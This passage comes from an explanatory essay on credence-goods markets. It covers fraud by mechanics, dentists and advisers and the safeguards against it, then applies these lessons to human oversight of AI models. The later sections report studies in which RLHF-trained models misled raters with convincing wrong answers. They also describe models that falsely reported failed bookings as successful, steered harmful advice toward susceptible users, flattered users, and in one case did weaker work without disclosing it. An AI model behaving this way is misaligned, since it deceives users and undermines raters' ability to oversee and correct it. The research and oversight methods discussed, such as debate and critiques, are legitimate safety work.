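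The economist Schneider tested the effect of reputation during his undercover visits to garages. On some visits he left a nearby address and said he was looking for a regular mechanic, and on others he said he was about to move away. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, the prospect of repeat business didn't improve the repairs, but it cut the average diagnosis fee by about 37%. The garages competed for his loyalty on the fee, which he could judge more easily than the repairs.

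Concern for reputation can even make service worse. Suppose a mechanic's last two customers needed new engines, and the next one does too. The mechanic may recommend a smaller repair to avoid becoming known for always replacing the engine. Economists have shown that this can happen in theory, though a laboratory test found hardly any sign of it.

Ratings let clients learn from other clients' experiences, and higher ratings were associated with better care in some of the medical studies. But ratings reflect only what clients noticed. If patients never learn that their fillings were unnecessary, collecting more of their ratings won't reveal the problem.

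### Price competition

In the 2011 experiment, competition more than doubled clients' average earnings, from 2.12 to 4.56, when liability already protected them. Experts' earnings fell to 1.23, less than they would have made by staying out of the market, so in real life some would presumably have left. Without liability or verifiability, competition also lowered prices but did not reduce undertreatment, which rose from 53% to 73%, though the increase wasn't statistically significant.

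In *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) used the same costs and values to compare experts who set their own prices with experts who had to charge 4 for the small service and 8 for the large one. Clients could choose their expert in every market. In some markets they saw only their own past dealings with each expert, and in others they saw all clients' past dealings. The table covers the first nine rounds, when experts still had future business to protect.

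| Prices | Whose history clients saw | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Their own | 31% | 71% | 70% |
| Fixed | Everyone's | 24% | 41% | 84% |
| Competitive | Their own | 58% | 78% | 59% |
| Competitive | Everyone's | 63% | 87% | 63% |

(Efficiency here is on a different scale from the earlier table, so the two aren't comparable.)

When prices were fixed, experts could attract clients only by treating them well, and clients tended to avoid experts who had undertreated them. When experts could set prices, those with a bad record could still attract clients by charging less. Experts charged an average of 7.30 for the large service before they first undertreated someone and 6.04 afterwards. Clients came back for the lower price, although experts then had almost nothing to gain from providing the large service, which cost them 6.

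Letting clients see everyone's history didn't reliably reduce undertreatment. It fell slightly under fixed prices and rose slightly under competition, but neither difference was statistically significant. The benefit of fixed prices didn't last either. In the last seven rounds, when professionals had little future business left to protect, undertreatment jumped to 87% under fixed prices, compared with 78% under competition.

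Evidence from real markets on whether competition reduces fraud is mixed. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a study of undercover tests by the German automobile club, which found less fraud at garages with more competitors within 10 kilometers. Garages in busy areas may differ in other ways. The Zurich dental study found no such link for dentists.

A client who chooses the cheapest expert should first make sure that somebody else guarantees the quality. Choosing by price is sensible when buying a standard medicine from a pharmacy, but not when choosing a surgeon.

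### Second opinions

Suppose the Zurich patient had visited two dentists chosen at random and agreed to a filling only if both recommended one. Since 28% of dentists recommended a filling, his chance of an unnecessary one would have fallen to about 8% (0.278²). Requiring both dentists to name the same tooth would have lowered the chance further, because the dentists who recommended fillings picked 13 different teeth between them.

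This calculation works because two dentists drawn at random don't share a motive to fill this man's teeth. If they had both learned to fill every shallow spot, they would agree and both be wrong. In theory, second opinions can never eliminate cheating, because if every expert were honest, nobody would pay to check, and cheating would become safe again.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Second opinions in markets for expert services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016), overtreatment fell significantly when clients could pay to consult another expert. Lowering the price led more clients to get a second opinion but didn't reduce overtreatment any further. When second opinions were expensive, what clients spent on them used up the benefit to the market as a whole.

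It is much less clear that clients gain by telling an expert about a second opinion. In *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020) took desktop computers with two ruined memory modules to 103 German repair shops. Some customers only asked for a repair. Others also mentioned another shop's diagnosis, which was either correct (a hardware problem) or wrong (an irreparable problem).

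| What the customer mentioned | Shops that fixed the computer | Average price of a successful repair |
|---|---|---|
| No other opinion | 76% | €189 |
| Another shop found a hardware problem | 68% | €212 |
| Another shop said it was irreparable | 79% | €242 |

The differences in repair rates and between the first two prices could be due to chance, but the customers with the wrong opinion paid significantly more. Bindra and colleagues suggest that the shops may have expected someone on a second visit to accept any offer. A customer who repeats a wrong diagnosis also reveals that she can't judge one, as in the earlier laptop experiment.

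These customers told the second shop about the first opinion as a warning. They would have done better to keep it to themselves and compare the two diagnoses afterwards. A patient can likewise ask a second doctor for a fresh assessment before mentioning the first doctor's opinion, but withholding test results or a list of medicines would be dangerous.

Clients may also need encouragement to get a second opinion. Since 2016, German patients have had a right to a free one before certain operations that doctors are prone to overuse, such as some spinal operations. Some Swiss insurers offer discounts of 10% to 15% to customers who promise to get a second opinion before certain kinds of surgery.

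Experts may respond in ways that make checking harder. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model in which experts recommend the large service to everybody, because a client who learned he had a minor problem could take that knowledge to a cheaper competitor. Baumann and Rasch (2023), in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, also allow for honest mistakes and find that more fraud may offset more accurate diagnosis. Both results are theoretical, but they are a reason not to expect too much from simply making second opinions available.

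### Separating the diagnosis from the sale

A dentist earns nothing by inventing a cavity if someone else has to fill it. In many countries doctors prescribe drugs and pharmacists sell them, partly for this reason. Separating diagnosis from treatment adds little work for drugs, since a pharmacist doesn't need to repeat the examination. It adds more when a mechanic has already taken an engine apart to find the fault, because a second mechanic would have to start again.

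Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report a laboratory test by Greiner and colleagues in which one doctor diagnosed the patient and another treated them. Prices fell and overtreatment dropped by 26%, but undertreatment rose by 19%. The overall gain in efficiency was only 5%, which could easily be due to chance.

Changing how doctors are paid, without splitting their work, involves a similar choice. In laboratory experiments, doctors and medical students overtreat more when they earn a fee for each service, and undertreat more when they get a fixed sum for each patient. The English solicitors who did the worst work under fixed sums fit this pattern. Patients can sometimes notice undertreatment, so a fixed sum at least shifts the failures toward ones they might complain about, though this helps little if the missing treatment was an early test for cancer.

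Separation also leaves the diagnosing expert with little reason to work hard. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* models a solution in which the client's report determines how the two experts split the payment. The client pays the same total for a small treatment whether or not he reports that it failed, so he has no reason to lie. But if he reports failure, the treating expert gets more of the money and the diagnosing expert gets less, which gives the diagnosing expert a reason to be careful. In the model this always restores the efficient outcome, though it wouldn't if the two experts secretly agreed to share the money.

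### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Disclosure is cheap, nobody has to give up income, and warning the client seems fair.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that telling clients about an adviser's conflict of interest can make things worse. In their main experiment, people guessed the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who knew more. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Clients didn't discount these advisers' advice enough, even when they knew about the conflict. Disclosure also led the advisers to exaggerate more. They could feel that it was acceptable to mislead a client who had been warned, and they gave higher figures because they expected the client to discount them.

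Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the client worse off. Suppose a jar holds $20, and an adviser with an undisclosed conflict says it holds $24, which the client believes. After disclosure, the adviser says $30 instead. The client, now more skeptical, subtracts $4 and guesses $26, so her error grows from $4 to $6.

Disclosing a conflict of interest face to face can also make advice harder to refuse. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe experiments in which clients trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. A patient whose surgeon tells her he owns shares in the implant's manufacturer may find it awkward to ask for time to think. The pressure eases if clients can decide in private.

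Other researchers found that disclosure reduced bias when clients could see how earlier advice had turned out or could punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to recognize. Advisers knew the right answer lay within a narrow range, and many gave answers outside it, so feedback exposed them as liars. In one experiment a client could punish bad advice with certainty. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection is a good one. Real advice is usually harder to classify as honest or dishonest, and a biased doctor can sincerely believe that the treatment she profits from is also the best. Disclosing her conflict doesn't tell the patient whether it has affected this recommendation.

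Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, found that the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest depends on how much more the adviser knows than the client. Disclosure may help when the gap is small, because the client has some knowledge to rely on, but it tends to harm clients when the gap is large. It can also lead them to reject good advice from an adviser whose conflict hasn't biased it. Disclosure improved decisions when clients could also consult an unbiased adviser, and having one mattered more than anything else Robertson tested. However, clients were poor at judging when they needed one.

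A warning is most useful if the client can act on it. A financial adviser who tells a client "I earn a commission on this fund" helps more by also giving the number of an adviser who doesn't earn one.

### Clients who know more

Being better informed does not always help clients either. Taxi passengers who knew the way across Athens were protected from detours, but customers who guessed what was wrong with their laptop just paid more for the repair. Knowledge seems to help when clients have enough of it to contradict the expert.

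Clients can get better service by showing that they know a single relevant fact. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a study in China by Currie and colleagues in which each doctor saw a pair of undercover patients. Doctors were less likely to prescribe antibiotics to the patient who showed some knowledge of them. In Germany, people who appeared to know less about finance received worse financial advice.

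But information can also make a client easier to exploit. If an expert knows that a client has read about his symptoms and fears the worst, she can recommend the expensive treatment with less risk that he will refuse. In a laboratory experiment, Schneider and colleagues found that when experts could see what clients had learned, they cheated those with worrying information more often, while clients with reassuring information benefited. A patient who has read something worrying would therefore be wise not to mention it at first.

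### Licensing and peer review

The safeguards discussed so far are mostly meant to keep capable experts honest. Licensing and peer review can also guard against incompetent ones.

About a quarter of the shops in the second-opinion experiment couldn't fix the computer, although the university's technicians thought an expert should find the fault in under ten minutes. Bindra and colleagues attribute this mainly to lack of skill, since almost anyone in Germany can open a computer repair shop with little or no training. An exam would presumably have kept some of these shops out of the market.

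Skill matters a lot even when everyone is honest. *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 576 participants in which 40% of clients had a major problem. The small service cost 20 to provide, the large one cost 60, and an unsolved problem cost the client 150. Giving everyone the large service would cost 60 on average. Following a perfect diagnosis would cost 36. Following a diagnosis that is right 70% of the time would cost 56.4, counting the problems left unsolved, which is only 3.6 less than giving everyone the large service. As the theory predicted, experts with the poorer diagnosis chose the efficient service less often, and clients were less willing to trade with them.

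A license shows that someone once passed a test of knowledge, but it is little evidence of their motives. The Zurich dentists who recommended needless fillings were all qualified. A professional title does not guarantee better work either, since the English nonlawyers did better than solicitors on most measures.

Training can also spread mistakes. In a laboratory experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, professional car mechanics provided unnecessary services more often than other participants, possibly because of habits they learned on the job. The Indian insurance agents' official study guide recommended the wrong product. If the people who write a licensing exam share a false belief, applicants must repeat it to enter the profession.

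Peer review is better suited to everyday work, because reviewers look at real cases. The solicitors who marked legal files in the English study could see missing steps that a client wouldn't know to look for. But reviewers can judge only what is in the file. If a dentist records a cavity that isn't there, the reviewer needs the x-ray as well as the notes to catch the error. Reviewers may also be reluctant to criticize colleagues, and they can't correct an error that the whole profession shares, such as surgeons' former belief that keyhole operations helped arthritic knees.

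### Matching the safeguard to the failure

The best place to start is the failure the client most fears. A patient worried about needless surgery gets little from a guarantee that the surgery will succeed, but a lot from the opinion of a second surgeon who won't be doing the operation. A business owner worried that a lawyer will miss deadlines can ask the lawyer's former clients rather than consult another lawyer.

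In the table, "another expert of equal ability" means someone who could have made the original diagnosis. Less able experts can still catch some mistakes, but only on points they know at least as well as the first expert does. None of these safeguards helps with a failure that nobody can detect.

| Safeguard | Failures it addresses | Who could detect them without it | Needs another expert of equal ability? |
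|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Undertreatment | The client, later | Often, to prove the case |
| Verifiability | Overcharging | Only another expert | No, if the client can recognize the service |
| Reputation and ratings | Rudeness, delay and obvious undertreatment | The client, at once or later | No |
| Price competition | High prices | The client, at once | No |
| Second opinion | Overtreatment and hidden undertreatment | Only another expert | **Yes** |
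| Separate diagnosis and treatment | Overtreatment for profit | Only another expert, or someone with statistics on many clients | **Yes**, to make the diagnosis independently |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Biased advice, if the client can go elsewhere | Only another expert, or someone with statistics on many clients | **Yes**, for the client to act on the warning safely |
| Better-informed clients | The few failures they have learned to check | Only another expert | Only to supply the information |
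| Licensing | Sincere errors from lack of skill | Only another expert | **Yes**, to set the standard |
| Peer review | Undertreatment, overtreatment and sincere errors that show in the records | Only another expert, or someone with statistics on many clients | **Yes** |

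## Testing what lay raters miss in AI models

Each of these safeguards is worth adopting only if lay raters miss the failures it addresses. Researchers can check this more easily with AI models than with doctors, because they can ask a model the same question a thousand times and no patient has to go without treatment. They can also compare the model with a copy saved before it was trained on human ratings, to find out whether that training made its mistakes harder to spot.

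### False approvals before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with two kinds of task. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The researchers could check the model's answers in both tasks because several people with no time limit had already settled the reading questions, and the puzzles came with an average of about 34 automatic tests each.

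The raters were 35 native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew the programming language. The English speakers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. All the raters earned more for correct judgments, and none knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

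| Measure | Reading | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that raters approved, before RLHF | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved, after RLHF | 65.1% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken judgments of any kind, before RLHF | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken judgments of any kind, after RLHF | 58.5% | 45.7% |

The first two rows give the *false-positive rate*, which is the share of wrong answers that raters approved. After the model was trained, this rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in reading and 18.3 in programming, a relative increase of about 60%. Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, because the trained model's mistakes might otherwise have been on harder questions. Raters approved more answers overall after training, but the model's answers were hardly more often correct, and the readers' judgments were less accurate than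 chance.

What is a rater's approval worth at these rates? Write c for the share of answers that are right, t for the share of right answers that raters approve, and f for the false-positive rate. Then

share of approved answers that are right = c × t / (c × t + (1 − c) × f)

Suppose that half of 100 reading answers are right, and that raters approve 70% of the right ones, or 35, both before and after training. Before training they also approve 20.5 wrong ones, so 63% of the approved answers are right. After training they approve 32.6 wrong ones, and that share falls to 52%. An approved answer is then barely more likely to be right than one picked at random from the 100.

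RLHF changed the kind of mistakes the model made. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and some rested on invented statistics. In one programming puzzle, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, while the one written afterwards passed only 26.8% but passed every test the rater thought of. The later programs were also harder to read. Raters made more mistakes after RLHF even though they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the increase.

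### Short of time or short of knowledge?

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which take most people about 15 minutes to read. Raters with three minutes could only search for the relevant part. Wen and colleagues didn't test longer time limits, so some of the false approvals might disappear if companies gave raters more time.

The raters in the experiment weren't really laypeople either. A programming student who misses a bug in ten minutes might find it in an hour, but the woman who preferred the friendly answer about verapamil could spend all afternoon on it and still miss the interaction. The experiment is therefore better evidence about raters who lack time than about raters who lack knowledge.

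The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters each, and are now old. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward was cruder than a commercial system's, but it correlated with human ratings almost as well as the raters' judgments correlated with each other (0.59, compared with 0.63). When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model's mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from what the original reward failed to check.

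A more damaging criticism came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), who had hoped to build on the work. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they found that the training code cut each passage to about a tenth of its usual length. According to another AI model used as a checker, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, but it could still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

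Chandna and colleagues then used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. This is the opposite of the original result, which is a good reason not to treat the 24-point rise as an estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. But they reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human ratings, so we don't know whether people would have found the 28% of answers that were still wrong more convincing than before.

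The programming result has held up better. The procedure cut off roughly a third of the puzzles and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, according to *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of their critique that includes a reply from the original researchers. Nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes after the model was trained, though with so few people the average increase is only just statistically significant.

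The original researchers reply that many developers cut long texts, and that real raters can't check long sources either. The second point is fair, because a reward model without the passage is in much the same position as a rater without a pharmacist. But a commercial model has usually read about the drugs, whereas the model in the original experiment hadn't read the passage. Chandna and colleagues gave the passage to both the model and the judge, and the original experiment withheld most or all of it from both, so neither tested the situation in the drug question, where the model has the information and the judge doesn't.

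Other work is consistent with the original result. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that more than 80% of a model's answers got a perfect satisfaction score after RLHF, an increase of 48%. Empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements also became more common in a test based on shopping advice.

### Medical answers that people called valid

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, came closer to testing ignorance. They collected 150 patient questions and doctors' replies from a medical website, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as accurate and 44% as less accurate. The researchers then showed 96 laypeople a mix of doctors' answers and both kinds of AI answer, without saying who had written them.

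| Answer | Called valid | Trust (out of 5) | Would follow it (out of 5) | Easy to understand (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 | 3.97 |
| AI, accurate | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.58 |
| AI, less accurate | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 | 4.48 |

Shekar and colleagues stress that people rated the less accurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. Comparing the less accurate AI answers with the more accurate ones is more useful here, because AI wrote both. By the formula above, a layperson's approval raises the chance that an AI answer is accurate from 56% to only 58%. Disapproval is more informative. If a layperson calls an answer invalid, the chance that it is one of the less accurate ones rises from 44% to about 67%. But people disapproved of fewer than one AI answer in ten, so a company that relied on their disapproval would catch few of the less accurate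 answers. Low ratings of heart surgeons were likewise more useful to patients than high ones.

The 87% figure may overstate how gullible the people in this study were. An answer counted as less accurate if one physician approved it and the other three said "maybe", so some of these answers may have been acceptable. The physicians also knew they were judging an AI, which may have lowered their marks. In a side experiment, physicians who knew the source gave AI answers lower marks than doctors' answers, but there was no significant difference in the marks from a separate group who didn't know the source.

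People seem to have liked the AI's clarity. The doctors on the website often wrote hurried notes, while the AI wrote in ordinary sentences. It is reasonable to prefer an answer you can understand, but that preference doesn't show whether the medical advice is correct.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated AI models' answers to questions like those patients ask. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. But with Gemini, laypeople put more trust in the answers that physicians considered more accurate. The groups are too small to rank the two models, but the different results are a reason to test lay ratings separately for each model, just as patients' ratings can be useful in one clinic and useless in another.

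### Legal advice that nobody marked

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared advice from ChatGPT with advice from British lawyers on 18 problems about traffic, planning and property. In the first experiment, 100 people rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice. Those who didn't know the source gave the AI an average of 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. Those who did know gave the AI 7.42 and the lawyers 7.30, a difference that could easily be chance. In a second experiment, 78 people who didn't know the source also rated the AI higher, by 7.08 to 6.82.

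The AI's legal answers were shorter than the lawyers' but scored as harder to read, so ease of reading can't explain why people preferred them. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. If so, laypeople liked the AI's medical answers because they were clear and its legal answers because they were difficult, and neither preference has much to do with whether the advice is right.

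The study is weaker evidence of overtrust than it looks, because nobody checked whether the advice was correct. If the AI's advice was better, people were right to prefer it. One of the problems shows what they might have missed. A council has told a homeowner to use plain timber instead of metal for his new fence. The AI advised him to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence of permitted height usually needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its color or material unless the house is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who followed the AI could give up a legal fence and still be satisfied with the advice.

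Laypeople can also cause a bad answer by leaving key facts out of their question. In *LexPilot* (2026), 16 undergraduates spent two minutes reading about a real Chinese civil case and then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the plaintiff. The law students included 86.6% of the key facts and the others 68.1%. If a model doesn't ask for the missing facts, it may give advice that suits the case as described but not the actual case, and a rater who sees only the question and the answer can't notice the error.

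### Financial advisers that people couldn't tell apart

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, compared people's stock rankings with a right answer based on an expert's scores. They recruited 64 people at a university and gave each the story of a fictional investor, such as someone who wanted steady dividends. Playing this investor, the participants discussed four stocks with an AI adviser and ranked them. A financial expert had already scored how well each stock suited the investor, and the researchers took a closer match between the participant's ranking and the expert's to mean that the adviser had guided the participant better. They scored the match from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order, with 0 meaning no relationship.

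Clients scored 0.11 with an adviser that had no information about the investor's needs. Another adviser began with questions about those needs. Its clients scored 0.48 when it interpreted most of the answers correctly and −0.23 when it didn't, so in the second case its advice seems to have steered them toward the wrong stocks. Some of the misunderstandings arose because participants confused one kind of stock with another.

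Participants hardly noticed the difference. Even when the second adviser had understood its client, they gave it 5.9 out of 7 for understanding their needs, compared with 5.8 for the adviser that knew nothing about them. This is surprising because clients ought to be able to judge this part of the service, but they can't tell whether an adviser has used what they told it unless they know which stocks suit people like them.

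The researchers also compared a cheerful, outgoing adviser with a cautious one. People were more willing to use the cheerful one again (5.5 against 4.9), although its clients ranked the investments less accurately (0.12 against 0.26). With only four stocks to rank and about 30 people, the gap in rankings could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that people prefer bad advisers. But they did prefer the adviser that emphasized each investment's good points and passed over serious drawbacks. The model was small, and nobody was investing their own money.

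### Training on users' approval

Paid raters reveal little about themselves, so a model can learn only what pleases them on average. A user may tell the model personal details, such as her divorce, that it could use to tailor its answers to her. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a model directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They simulated the users with other AI models and started from a small model that already had safety training.

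In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error, and it learned to report that the booking had gone through. In another, users talked about their problems as they would to a therapist. Those who wanted to take drugs or steal rewarded the model for encouraging them, and it learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

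Most real users wouldn't reward harmful advice. Williams and colleagues therefore made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting susceptible and had the rest reward sensible advice. The model learned to recognize the 2% from their background stories and gave harmful advice mainly to them, even when the stories didn't describe them as gullible. Athens taxi drivers similarly overcharged mainly passengers who seemed not to know the fares.

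Such a model is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, a tester who tries the model on 50 random users has a 36% chance of meeting none of them, and a tester who always plays a sensible, independent user would never see the problem. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, with disappointing results. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This improved scores on the standard tests but hardly reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy setting. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the lies. But the model then learned to talk people out of the trip, for instance by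 asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Travelers may never notice this manipulation, whereas they would discover a false booking at the airport at the latest.

No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows that training can find such users if they exist, but not how many there are.

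In a milder case involving real users, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 that had made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Trials with users had looked good before the release, though some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. Even Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the evidence on paid raters, accept that training on user feedback has led commercial systems to mislead people.

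Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes when a bias in preference data skews the reward and, through it, the trained model's behavior. By the formula for market and training pressure, if 55% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with them and 45% prefer one that corrects them, a model that starts out giving either equally often will agree 88% of the time after training with a weak penalty (β = 0.1).

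Developers can reduce sycophancy once they look for it. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 was substantially less sycophantic. Sycophancy is easier to correct than a missing drug warning because testers can recognize misplaced praise for a terrible business plan without medical training.

### Sorting the results by who could detect the failure

People who rate models show the same pattern as clients judging doctors, lawyers and financial advisers. They notice muddled answers but miss faults that take expert knowledge or many cases to recognize. The table places the main results on the same five levels. "Later" covers both a user who sees the outcome and a rater who has time to finish checking.

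| Who could detect the failure | Failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The rater, at once | An argument that contradicts itself (Wen and colleagues) | Raters often caught it |
| The rater or user, later | A program that passes easy tests and fails hard ones (Wen and colleagues) | After RLHF, raters approved 48% of wrong programs |
| The rater or user, later | A false report of a successful booking (Williams and colleagues) | Simulated users rewarded it |
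| Only another expert | A less accurate medical answer (Shekar and colleagues) | Laypeople called 87% of them valid |
| Only another expert | Investment advice that ignores the client's needs (Takayanagi and colleagues) | Clients rated it almost as highly as better advice |
| Only someone with statistics on many users | Harmful advice to 2% of users (Williams and colleagues) | Standard tests missed it |
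| Nobody, with present knowledge | No example | None of these tests could find one |

The table has no row for the legal study because nobody graded the advice. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done weaker work on some tasks without disclosing it. The company's researchers first noticed this in their own work with the model, then confirmed it by comparing matched tasks.

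Only Wen and colleagues compared real people's judgments of a model before and after it was trained, and their raters knew the subject. The studies with laypeople tested finished models, so they can't show whether training caused the failures that people missed. A company could find out for its own model by having laypeople judge it both before and after training.

### How to run such a test

1. Choose one kind of failure and one kind of user, such as missed drug interactions and patients with no medical training. An average over every subject could hide a serious weakness in one of them.

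2. Collect questions in laypeople's own words. If pharmacists write them, they will mention every relevant medicine, and the test will be too easy for the model.

3. Establish the right answers before anyone rates the model. At least three specialists should work separately and without knowing which answers come from an AI. Set aside the questions on which they disagree. Where possible, check their verdicts against something other than opinion, because specialists can share a mistake.

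4. Have the model answer each question before and after its training on human ratings, with the same instructions and the same information both times. Make sure that it receives the whole question, and that the reward model did too during training.

5. Show the same answers to lay raters and to a fresh group of specialists, in random order and without naming the source. Nobody should see two versions of the same question. Ask separately whether the answer is correct, whether they would follow it, and whether they liked it. If specialists catch an error that laypeople miss, the problem is knowledge. If both miss it, the error may be unusually subtle, or everyone may need more time.

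6. Give some raters the time that the company's paid raters normally get, and let others take as long as they like and look things up. A large difference between them means that slower rating would help. If there is little difference, the company needs specialists or some other form of help.

7. Vary the user. Ask some questions twice, once as a confident user and once as a worried or trusting one, and have specialists compare the answers.

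8. Collect enough wrong answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false approvals from 30% to 40%, the test needs about 350 wrong answers from each version of the model. A model that is right 95% of the time would have to answer about 7,000 questions to produce them. A cheaper method is to plant errors, for instance by having a pharmacist delete the warning from a good answer. But planted errors may not resemble the ones that training leaves behind. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately built to write flawed programs, and on their own model it did no better than guessing. Some of the errors should therefore be the model's own.

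9. Report the share of answers that are right, the share of right answers that raters approve, and the false-positive rate, each before and after training. If approval rises while accuracy stays the same, the extra approval isn't evidence of a better model. Putting the three figures into the formula gives the chance that an approved answer is right, which a manager can compare with the chance before anyone rated it. If lay approval moves that chance only from 56% to 58%, as it did for the medical answers, the company should spend the money on pharmacists.

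## Carrying the safeguards over to AI oversight

Pharmacists work slowly and are expensive, so no company can have one help every rater. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to help raters while using fewer specialists. Most of these methods resemble a safeguard that clients of doctors and lawyers already have, but they tend to depend on conditions that the professions can usually take for granted, such as a second expert who doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

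### A second opinion from another model

Suppose the woman choosing between the two answers about verapamil also gets a note from another AI model pointing out that Answer A leaves out an interaction with ritonavir, one of the drugs in Paxlovid. She still knows nothing about pharmacology and couldn't have spotted the omission herself, but she can look up the two drug names and check whether the note is right.

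*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites work by Saunders, McAleese and their colleagues in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, and the hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

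Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Half of the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half held skeptical ones. In some sessions two copies of the model debated the claim, and in others a single copy argued for a side the researchers had picked at random. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar comparison on little-known scientific topics, with a newer model as debater and adviser.

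| Study | Help from AI | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The single adviser was persuasive even when it was wrong. In the COVID-19 study, when it argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49% of them kept their answer.

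But a single adviser that argues for the wrong side half the time is easy to beat. Commercial models are right much more often than that, so these experiments probably overstate how much debate would add to an ordinary answer. The second study's 16-point gain is also less impressive than it looks. People chose between two statements, so guessing would have scored 50%, and some of the gain may be recovery from an unlucky start. Judging by its percentages, the study had about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the 9-point gap between their final scores.

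Even after a debate, people were wrong on 30% to 42% of the questions, but they were right more often when they were confident. Carro and colleagues found that 61% of all judgments after a debate were right, compared with 74% of those in which people rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A company could keep the confident judgments and send the others to a specialist.

Results are more mixed when a weaker AI model is the judge. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but cut that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 48%. Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation, based on tests of five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair wrote the answers and the critiques, and the weaker one judged. Criticism helped in three pairs, cutting the share of wrong answers the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points.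 In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critique to read.

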